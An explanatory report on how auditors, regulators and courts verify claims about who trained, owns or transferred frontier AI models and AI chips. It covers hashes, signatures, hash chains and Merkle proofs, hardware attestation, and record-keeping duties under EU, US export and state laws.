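# Verifying records of who trained, owned or transferred frontier AI models and compute

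## The claims, the records and the people who check them

Verifying AI records means checking the evidence behind statements about who trained a frontier AI model, who owns it, and where the model or the chips behind it have gone. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders rarely see this work, but many of them need to know whether the statements are true, because governments restrict exports of the chips, the European Union regulates the largest models, and investors put large sums into both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing that went into training a model.

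The evidence consists of records. Guidance from the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for digital archives, quotes the international standard on records management, which defines a record as information that a person or organisation creates, receives and maintains "as evidence and as an asset". Some records are statements signed by a named person or body, on paper or electronically. Others are machine logs, which a computer system writes automatically as events occur.

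### One claim and the records behind it

A hypothetical company says it trained a model from scratch on 4,000 rented chips for 80 days from 9 March, and on 15 October sold the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training). This statement contains at least five separate claims, and they rest on different records.

| Part of the claim | Records that would support it | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
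| The company trained the model | Training logs, checkpoints, code and settings | The company's engineers and machines |
| It started from scratch | The setting for the starting weights, the earliest checkpoints | The company's engineers and machines |
| It trained in spring | Start and end times in the logs, daily usage on the cloud bills | The company, the cloud provider |
| It used rented chips | Purchase orders, the lease or cloud contract, cloud bills, bank payments | The company, the cloud provider, the bank |
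| It sold the weights in autumn | The sale contract, any licence, the payment, a log of the file transfer | The company, the buyer, the bank |

As the right-hand column shows, renting chips leaves records with a provider and a bank, neither of which works for the company. For the first two rows, there is usually no outside party. The wording of the documents also matters. A licence normally lets the buyer use the weights while the seller keeps ownership, so a company that only licensed its model did not sell it.

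Understanding the logs and checkpoints requires knowing what a training run produces. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. When a company trains a model from scratch, the weights start random. The program predicts the next piece of a text, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a great many times, periodically writing a line to the training log with the step number, the time and the size of the error.

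Training produces a file of weights. If the invented company's model has 100 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is 200 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. Whoever has the file can run the model. Copying it leaves the original in place, so a seller who delivers the weights in October may well still have them in November.

Long training runs crash because chips and cables fail, so engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and can restart from the latest one. The checkpoints also show an auditor the model at successive stages of training, and the earliest ones are direct evidence of whether the company started from random weights.

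Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators use it to decide which models deserve attention. The invented company declares 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Companies often calculate this figure instead of measuring it, so it can be wrong even if no one lied.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Two tools from cryptography turn up in almost every method for checking these records.

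A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a string that looks unrelated and begins 185f8db3. Similarly, changing a single weight in a 200-gigabyte file of weights changes the file's hash. If a sale contract includes the hash of the weights, the buyer can hash the file that arrives and check that it matches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) extends the idea to safety testing. A protected area of a chip would hash the weights when the company tests the model, and a checker would compare the result with the hashes from training and deployment. If they match, the company tested the same model that it trained and deployed. The paper describes the technology as close to ready, but one to four years away.

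Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash doesn't show who issued a record. A digital signature helps show this by using two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. When the cloud provider issues a bill for 4,000 chips, its software hashes the bill and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which is sent with the bill. The auditor then runs a program that checks the bill and signature using the public key. If someone at the company has changed 4,000 to 5,000, the check fails. If the check passes, somebody with the provider's private key signed exactly this text. The number could still have been wrong when it was signed, or a thief could have stolen the key and signed the bill.

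*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed training record that covers the data and its versions, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. It also includes hashes of the training log and the finished model. The model's hash ties the record to one file, so a company cannot attach one model's clean record to another model. The record does not prove that its entries were true when the company made them.

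### Four questions to ask of any record

An auditor who receives a record wants to know whether it is authentic, meaning that it comes from the person or machine it appears to come from, and whether it is accurate, complete and correctly dated.

Archivists and accountants ask much the same questions but group them differently. The Digital Preservation Coalition treats the date as part of authenticity. Under reliability, it asks for a "full and accurate representation" of the facts, which combines accuracy and completeness. *AS 1105*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces, or the company's controls over them. It separately lists the assertions that an asset exists at a given date and that the company holds the rights to it. It helps to keep the four questions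 separate because a record can pass three of them and fail the fourth. The invented company can provide an example of each failure.

If a company loses a cloud bill and a clerk types a new one under the provider's letterhead, the new bill is a forgery, even if the clerk remembers every number and date correctly and leaves nothing out. An auditor who discovers the forgery will reasonably doubt everything else in the folder.

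A training log can be authentic but inaccurate. For example, a log might come from the company's own machines and cover every step with the correct times. But if an engineer loaded another developer's published weights at the start and typed "random" into the field for the starting weights, the software would copy that entry into the log. The log would then appear to support the company's false claim to have trained the model from scratch.

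The sale contract could be backdated. The buyer and seller might sign it in January, with the true price and terms, but date it 15 October so that the sale falls into the previous year's accounts. Digital signatures alone would not expose this, because the signers' own computers supply the date. Exposing it requires a timestamp from an outside party.

Whether the records are complete is harder to check than whether each one is genuine, correct and properly dated. Suppose that the cloud bill passes those three checks and lists 4,000 chips for 80 days, but the company also rented 3,000 chips from a second provider for the same run and did not disclose that bill. An auditor who sees only the first bill will miss more than 40 per cent of the chips. Studying that bill more closely would not expose the omission, because the bill is accurate but the set of records is incomplete.

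In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose requiring organisations to declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Their scheme is built around the difference between checking that these declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Checking completeness means looking for both undeclared work on known clusters and clusters that have been kept secret. They also argue that such a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will pick the check least likely to catch him.

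In an ordinary audit, the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document is not genuine or that someone has altered its terms. It puts more weight on where evidence comes from. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else.

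A cloud bill falls between these categories. The provider writes it, but the auditor often gets it as an electronic file from the company, which could have edited it. According to PCAOB (2025), a rule for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 requires auditors to find out how the company received and kept such files. They must also test whether the company changed the files, or test the controls that should prevent this. The simpler remedy is to ask the provider in writing. All of this is law only for financial audits. For audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a body similar to the PCAOB to oversee the auditors.

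### Who checks, and what they want to know

Export-control agencies care mainly about the chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, needs to know whether controlled chips are still with the customers and in the countries it authorised. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a paper check. The checker compares the purchase order, the invoice and the buyer's statement of intended use with the export licence, then compares the licence application with the carrier's tracking data, the shipping documents and the warehouse's receiving reports. They rate this check's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They think it would work on its own only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. In the invented case,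 the agency would be more interested in the cloud provider, which has the chips, than in the company that rented them.

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It would ask the company who trained the model, on what data and with how much compute.

Auditors check records for people who cannot see them, such as investors, insurers, customers and sometimes regulators. When a company offers chips or model weights as security for a loan, the lender wants to know that the assets exist, that the company owns them and that nobody else has a prior claim. A buyer of model weights also wants to confirm ownership, and to know that the model is what the seller described. It is a serious problem if the price assumed a model trained from scratch and the model was actually built from another one without this being disclosed.

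Courts usually see the records last, after one of these relationships has gone wrong. Unlike most other checkers, they can order a party to hand over documents it would rather withhold. Brundage and colleagues expect that an earlier audit could help a developer in court, as evidence that it had acted with reasonable care.

### Why self-reporting is still the usual basis

All these checkers depend on the developer for most of what they know about a training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that the EU, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but that these reports do not replace outside verification. The documents that developers publish alongside their models also "remain self-declared statements" without cryptographic checks or outside oversight,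 according to *AIBoMGen* (2026).

Companies have reason to keep training records secret, because the best evidence of how they trained a model is the weights, data and code, which are also the most valuable things they have. Baker and colleagues note that a declaration of what a company does with its chips contains this material, while a declaration of which chips it owns is much less sensitive. Companies are therefore likely to be more forthcoming about hardware than about training.

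Training runs are also hard to verify by repeating them, because two runs with identical code and data can end in different weights, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. Even an auditor who could afford to repeat the invented company's entire run might get different weights, and the mismatch would prove nothing. They built a system that uses a security chip to tie the finished weights to the data and code used to train them. It worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and nobody had yet tested its robustness. Aguirre and Millet also note that developers have incentives to under-report how much training went into a model.

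Cost is another constraint. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI developers into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they loosely estimate at $300,000 to $600,000, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, which costs perhaps $1 million or more, auditors get records of how the company allocated its compute and samples of its training logs. They could catch carelessness with these, but not a training run the company had hidden from them. Only the two highest levels aim to detect most deliberate deception as well as honest error, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Public agencies also lack resources. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and working with outdated technology.

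An unsupported self-report is weak evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that safety-test results which a developer reports about its own model give very little confidence on their own. Self-reports are still useful because they give checkers something to check. Avellar and Grunewald note that a data centre inspector can confirm that the right chips are present only with a record of which chips should be there. Similarly, once the invented company has declared 4,000 chips for 80 days from 9 March, those figures have to match the provider's bill and the bank's payment record, neither of which the company controls.

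## What counts as training, owning or transferring, and what the law requires on file

Whether the invented company trained and sold its model depends partly on what "trained" and "sold" mean. Laws define these terms differently, so a company can count as a model's developer under one law and as an ordinary user under another, and the records it must keep differ too.

### Four terms

A model's trainer is the person or company that directs the process of setting its weights. Some laws also count whoever starts that process. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained "or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which seems to cover a company that pays a contractor to do the engineering.

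The EU AI Act instead regulates the "provider", defined as anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even free of charge (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*). When several organisations build a model together, the provider is typically the one that coordinates the work, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. A company that buys a finished model and sells it under a new name fits this definition poorly, because it neither developed the model nor had anyone develop it.

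The owner of a chip or model is whoever holds legal title to it. Ordinary property law determines who owns chips. Ownership of weights is harder to determine because it is unsettled whether copyright protects them, and in practice it rests largely on contracts and trade-secret law. Owning a model also differs from owning shares in the company that trained it, and official forms sometimes cover only the shares.

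Control has a corporate meaning and a technical one. The RAISE Act uses the corporate meaning when it defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. Technical control is the ability to run, change or shut off a model or chip. A subsidiary might have technical control of weights that its parent owns, so a record that uses the phrase "controlled by" should specify whether the control is corporate or technical.

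A transfer can also mean either a change of owner or the movement of a copy or device. US export rules add a third meaning, the in-country transfer, which is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A server in Malaysia can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack if its operator hands it over to another company.

### Six hard cases

The table applies these terms to six common arrangements. It assumes that nobody has signed a contract that changes the usual position.

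| Arrangement | Who trained the model? | Who owns what? | Who has technical control? | What moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning another firm's model | The original developer trained the base, and the modifier trained the changes | Depends on the licence | The modifier, over its own copy | A copy of the base model's weights |
| Training on another model's outputs | The firm that ran the new training | That firm owns the new weights, subject to contract claims | That firm | Text, but no weights |
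| Merging models | The developers of the original models | Depends on every original licence | The firm that merged them | Copies of all the original weights |
| Renting chips through a cloud | The customer | The provider or its lessor owns the chips, and the customer owns the weights | The customer runs the software, and the provider can cut it off | The customer's data and code |
| Using chips abroad by remote access | The remote customer | As for any cloud rental | As for any cloud rental | Data and results cross the border, but the chips do not |
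| Downloading open weights | The publisher | The publisher keeps its rights and grants a licence | Each downloader, over its own copy | A copy to every downloader |

Fine-tuning can make it unclear who trained a model, because the original developer and the company that fine-tuned it can both truthfully claim to have trained it. A firm that downloads a model and trains it for another week has trained the version it sells, but not from scratch. A useful record would name the original model, include the hash of its weights and give the compute used in each stage separately.

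Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. A company sends another firm's model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The company can start from random weights and truthfully record that it did. The other model's influence comes through the data, so an auditor would need to check where the training text came from. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic data towards a model's training compute. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the replacement text has no such category.

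Many developers' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. A customer that breaks this term may owe damages, but the original developer would not normally own the new model's weights as a result.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same structure, often by averaging. Averaging a weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other gives 0.4. For two models with 100 billion weights each, this takes about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations (two multiplications and an addition per weight), which an AI chip can do in well under a second. The merged model may behave quite differently from either original, but merging involves no training, so there is no training log to inspect.

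In a cloud rental, the customer is the trainer, but the provider usually has better records of which machines ran and when. When the customer uses the machines remotely from another country, the evidence is split between countries. The shipping papers might show that a data centre in Malaysia bought the chips, while the customer contract shows that a company in China used them. An export file that names only the data centre would be accurate but would omit the company that used the chips.

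Downloading open weights usually gives the downloader a licence. The publisher cannot recall the file and may not know who has it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification or copying counts as deploying it, so publishing the weights and offering paid access over the internet both count. The law does not require a developer to record each recipient in either case.

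### When a modified model counts as a new one

Companies constantly adapt general-purpose models, so the EU needed a rule for fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set one based on compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act.

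According to Freshfields, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original.

Suppose the original model took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A modifier who uses 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 42 per cent of the original, exceeds the threshold and becomes a provider. One who uses 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 25 per cent, does not.

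The calculation requires the original developer's compute figure, which the modifier may not have. If the modifier can neither obtain nor estimate it, the threshold becomes one third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, for other models. (A model with systemic risk is, roughly, one capable enough to cause large-scale harm, and the AI Act presumes this above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.) The modification in the example took 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is 45 times the threshold for other models. The company would therefore become a provider if it could not determine the original model's compute, but would remain an ordinary user if it could. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure and keep the answer.

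The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu presents these fallback figures as if they were the ordinary thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports Freshfields' reading, since it compares the modification with the original model's training compute.

A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes, including the extra compute and data. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

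The rule applies only to companies that modify another provider's model. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result is "never a new model", according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), however much compute it uses. Two companies can therefore do identical work and end up with different documents if one modifies its own model and the other modifies somebody else's.

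Compute is a convenient measure, but it can miss changes that matter for provenance. The merged model above took far too little compute to approach the threshold. A chain of small modifications can also stay below it. If one company adds 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to the original and a second company adds the same again, neither reaches one third, though together they supply a third of the final model's compute. An auditor tracing a model's origin should ask about every stage, including those that created no legal duty.

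New York and Illinois use an absolute threshold instead. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the modified model appears to be a frontier model. In the EU the second company would not be a provider, because it added only 22 per cent of the original compute.

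It is less clear whether the second company is a frontier developer in New York or Illinois. New York's definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company itself used only a fifth of the threshold. The Illinois definition lacks that phrase and covers anyone who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the specification. The specification includes the original run, so the company is more likely to qualify in Illinois.

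South Korea applies a test that does not depend on compute. Its Ministry of Science and ICT, which funds companies to develop domestic foundation models, counts a model as built "from scratch" only if training started from random initial weights and the developer can trace the whole process. A merged model fails, and so does a fine-tuned model, even if the fine-tuning used ten times as much compute as the original training. A distilled model can meet the first condition, and the requirement for full traceability would then reveal the source of its training data. The dispute over Solar Open, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was about this standard.

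The Korean test is better than the EU test for determining who trained a model because it depends on where the weights came from. It is also harder to check, because a company can use bills to prove roughly how much compute it used, but not that its initial weights were random.

### What the law requires on file

The table covers the main record duties in the EU and the United States that bear on models and chips.

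| Law | What must be on file | For how long | Who may demand it | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up-to-date technical documentation covering the points in Annex XI | Article 53 sets no end date; the EU representative of a foreign provider keeps a copy for 10 years after release | The AI Office and national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
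| US export rules, 15 CFR Part 762 | Contracts, invoices, correspondence, accounts and export documents for each transaction | 5 years from the export or a later triggering event | BIS, customs and other federal agencies | Civil: $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher. Criminal, if wilful: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| New York RAISE Act | A current disclosure statement; the full text behind any redaction | Statement renewed at least every 2 years; redacted text kept for 5 years | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1,000 a day for uncorrected disclosures; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for false statements about catastrophic risk or safety compliance |
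| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in New York, plus the full audit report | Statement renewed at least every year; audit report kept while the model is deployed plus 5 years | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | As in New York |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors' registration details; a signed and dated statement in each covered audit report | No period in the legislature's summary | The Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

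These laws mostly require companies to keep descriptions and business documents. None of them lists training logs, checkpoints or hashes of the weights among the required records. An official may be able to obtain the underlying logs if they still exist, but a developer does not break any of the rules in the table merely by deleting early checkpoints to save storage.

### The EU's powers over developers

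The AI Act requires the most information about training. Under Article 53, a model's provider must draw up the documentation described in Annex XI and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's structure, number of parameters (weights), release date and licence, as well as the training method, the type and provenance of the data, the compute and the training time. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also agreed to keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after the model's release.

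The invented company declares 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. If it plans to offer the model in the EU, Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A company that plans a run of this size knows in advance that it will exceed the threshold, so it cannot wait until training ends to notify the Commission. An auditor can compare the notification date with the start date in the logs and the date the company ordered the chips.

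The duties on providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began, the Commission has been able to request the documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. This wording is broad enough to cover a training log if the Commission needs one for that purpose. The AI Office may first hold what the law calls a structured dialogue with the provider. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request, but it must give good reasons.

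A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider must answer, and may do so through its lawyers, but it remains responsible if their answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The reply is useful for later checks because it answers a precise question on a known date, and the provider can be penalised for getting it wrong. Orrick (2024) notes that fines cover incomplete as well as incorrect information, so a provider that supplies one accurate cloud bill and withholds a second could be liable. Fines apply only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

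According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of national representatives, to check compliance when earlier requests produced too little information or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as giving a false answer.

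Source code shows how the company says it trained the model, and a programming interface lets an expert query the finished model, but neither directly shows which weights the training started from. The phrase "other technical means" could cover a request for the weights or checkpoints, but it does not mention them.

### US export records and the cloud

The record-keeping rules in US export law apply to the transfer of an item from seller to buyer, and the law has little to do with who trained a model. Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations covers contracts, notes, financial records and other documents related to an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer.

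The five-year period starts from the latest of several events, including the export, any re-export or diversion the company knows about, and the end of the transaction. If a company ships chips to Malaysia in June 2026, it normally must keep the records until June 2031. If it learns that the buyer diverted the chips in 2029, the period runs to 2034. Once an agency has requested a record, the company may not destroy it without written permission, even after the period ends.

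The regulations also require a company that replaces its original papers with digital images to use a system that preserves the first image and records every change, who made it, and when. None of this information may be alterable afterwards. This is stricter than anything in the AI laws above, and it would make the clerk's retyped cloud bill easier to detect.

The penalties apply to false or misleading statements to BIS, including those in licence applications. Statements also remain in effect after a company makes them, so it has to report changes. For example, if an exporter tells BIS that a buyer says it will use the chips for weather forecasting, and later learns that the buyer is training language models, the exporter has to report this.

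Export controls do not cover remote access well. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, BIS treated the supply of computing over the internet as a service, not an export of the machine. A company in a restricted country could therefore use chips it was not allowed to buy, and the exporter's file would be complete without mentioning that use. BIS narrowed this gap in May 2025, when it warned that cloud companies might need a licence if they know a customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of certain countries, including China. Because this depends on what the cloud company knows, its customer records are important evidence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring remote use under export controls more generally.

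Open weights also fall largely outside these rules, which do not cover most software and technology published without restrictions on further distribution. Downloading open weights from abroad generally leaves no export record, although the hosting website may have a log.

### State registers and audits

New York comes closest to a public register of frontier developers. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

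The ownership information in the statement is mainly about who owns the company. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. (A beneficial owner is the person who benefits from the shares, even if they are in someone else's name.) If the developer or its parent trades on a stock exchange, the threshold is 50 per cent, so a founder with 49 per cent would not have to be named.

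The developer must renew the statement whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Officials would therefore learn that a model had changed owners, but the law's list of required contents does not include the model's name, its new owner or a hash of its weights. The office can require further information, so it could add these items to its own form. It will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

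The duty to file falls on large frontier developers, so it doesn't cover a company that buys a frontier model but has never trained one. But the penalty clause applies to "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure, so a cautious buyer would file anyway.

Illinois copied this system almost word for word, with yearly renewal, and its version also begins on 1 January 2027. The daily penalty in both states is small for companies of this size. Leaving a false disclosure uncorrected for a year costs $365,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of the minimum revenue that brings a developer under the rule. The larger fines apply to false statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its own safety framework. A lie about who trained the model would not obviously trigger them. Both states also excuse good-faith statements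 that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to the weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. This leaves another gap, because a thief could copy an entire frontier model without creating a reportable incident under that heading.

Illinois also requires independent audits of frontier developers, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to do so. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and take no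 copies. The lead auditor must sign a report describing the method and the kind of information reviewed.

The Illinois audit tests whether the developer has followed its published safety framework, which must cover how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. An auditor might look at access logs for that purpose, but has no duty to confirm who trained the model, how much compute it took or who owns it. A buyer who wants those answers would have to pay for a separate audit. The Illinois report would still help, because it describes the evidence in a way that shows whether the auditor saw original records or relied on summaries. The developer must publish a redacted copy.

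California has concentrated on the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may offer or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law, and they may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate. An earlier draft would have made the agency keep certain reports for as long as the auditor stayed enrolled plus 10 years. The summary of the final law does not mention this, so anyone who expects to rely on a Californian audit several years later has reason to keep their own copy.

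## How machine logs differ from signed papers as evidence

Most of the documents these laws require are signed papers, physical or electronic, while the most detailed evidence about a training run is usually a machine log. A signature ties the signer to a statement, so a checker can question the signer and a court can hold them liable. A log is a system's record of events, and nobody vouches for any single line, so its reliability depends on how people built, configured and guarded that system.

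The invented company's training log could go wrong at any of these points. If the logging software has a bug that repeats lines after a crash, the log will show more steps than the machines ran. If an engineer sets the software to record only every hundredth step, the other 99 will be missing from the log. And if an administrator can edit the file, an auditor cannot tell whether they did.

| | Signed paper | Machine log |
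|---|---|---|
| Authorship | A named person or organisation | A system, often under an account that several people can use |
| Typical error | A single slip, such as a wrong digit | One fault that recurs in every line it affects |
| Forgery | A fake letterhead or a stolen signing key | An edited file, or a script that writes invented lines |
| Volume | A few pages that a person can read | Up to hundreds of millions of entries, which only software can read |
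| Completeness | The signer chooses what to mention | The settings determine what the system records, and the owner decides what to keep |
| Liability | The signer | Nobody, until a person or company submits or certifies the log |

Machine logs contain far more data than signed papers. If the company's 80-day run takes a step every 10 seconds, the training log has 691,200 lines. If each of the 4,000 chips also reports its temperature and power use once a minute, that adds about 461 million readings. An auditor can run calculations on this data that would be impossible with a two-page letter, but there is too much of it for a person to read.

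Many records combine features of machine logs and signed papers. A training log can include settings that an engineer typed in, and a cloud bill starts as a usage log that the provider's software totals and signs. A server can digitally sign thousands of bills a day without anyone looking at them. Such a bill commits the provider as an organisation, but perhaps no employee can say from memory whether the number of chips is right.

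### How to make a log tamper-evident

An ordinary log is a text file, and a person with the right access can change a line without leaving a trace. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American telecoms laboratory Bellcore, published the basic remedy in 1991. They wanted to prove when a digital document existed without trusting the company that dated it, so they linked each document's hash to the previous one in what is now called a hash chain.

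In a training log, the software would hash the first line, then hash each later line together with the previous line's hash. Each hash therefore depends on its own line and all the lines before it. If an engineer later changes the error recorded at step 12, the hash for step 12 and all later hashes change.

The engineer could recompute the whole chain in a few seconds after editing a line, so the chain only helps if someone outside the company already has one of the later hashes. Cryptographers call a hash handed over in advance a commitment, because the company can no longer swap the file behind it unnoticed. If the company sends its latest hash to the auditor every evening, an edit made in June to a line from March will produce a chain that doesn't match the auditor's copies. The auditor still won't detect an edit made on the day the line was written, before that evening's hash goes out.

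To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor also needs every later entry. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, avoids this. For a log of eight entries, A to H, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, giving AB, CD, EF and GH. It does the same with these to get ABCD and EFGH, then hashes those two together to get the root, a single hash. The company gives the auditor only the root.

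If the company later wants to show that entry C was in the log, it provides C and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash of D and the combined hashes AB and EFGH. The auditor hashes C and combines the result with the hash of D to get CD. Combining CD with AB gives ABCD, and combining ABCD with EFGH gives the root. If this matches the root on file, the log contained C in exactly this form. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for the training log's 691,200 lines needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

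The auditor will also want to know that the company has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor received one root when the log had six entries and another when it had eight. The company provides ABCD, EF and GH as a consistency proof. The auditor combines ABCD with EF, which must give the old root. The auditor then combines EF with GH, and combines ABCD with the result, which must give the new root. ABCD and EF appear in both calculations, so the first six entries cannot have changed.

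Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security, uses both proofs on a large scale. Browsers recognise websites by certificates, and in 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, issued themselves a false one for Google. Google's engineers then designed logs in which certificate companies record what they issue, so that website owners can look for certificates they never requested. A log's operator could still show different versions to different people, but monitors can catch this by comparing the roots they receive. An auditor and the EU AI Office could use the same comparison to catch a developer that sent them different roots.

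None of these methods exposes an entry that was false when the software wrote it. An engineer who loaded another developer's weights but recorded the starting weights as "random" would create a log that passes every proof. A company could go further and run a script alongside the real training that writes an invented log, then send the auditor that log's root hash every evening. Commitments make such deception harder, because the company must decide on its account before it knows what anyone will ask and cannot revise it afterwards.

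### What hardware attestation adds

Checkers can keep out some false entries by controlling which software writes the log. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about what software a machine is running. The manufacturer puts a private key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each program before it runs and stores the hashes where ordinary software cannot overwrite them. A checker sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs it with the hashes, so the company cannot replay an old answer. The checker then verifies the signature and certificate, and compares the hashes with those of software someone has already reviewed.

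If everything matches, a genuine chip has attested to exactly the reviewed software. At the invented company, that software could generate the random starting weights itself and log that it had done so, so the engineer would have no field to fill in. Aguirre and Millet's security-chip system for fine-tuning works similarly.

The checker still has to trust several parties. The chip's manufacturer must have designed it well and kept the keys secret, and the software's reviewers must have understood it. Someone must also keep attackers away from the machine, because researchers have more than once extracted such keys from commercial processors. This is a problem for AI training because the machines usually sit in a building that belongs to the company under examination or its supplier. A government may also be reluctant to rely on keys that a manufacturer in a rival country controls. And a chip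 can only attest to its own machine, so attestation will not reveal that the company also trained on undisclosed machines.

### American rules of evidence

Suppose the buyer sues the invented company in a US federal court, claiming that the company did not train the model from scratch. The company offers its training log in defence. The judge would have to consider whether the log is hearsay and whether the company has shown that the log is genuine.

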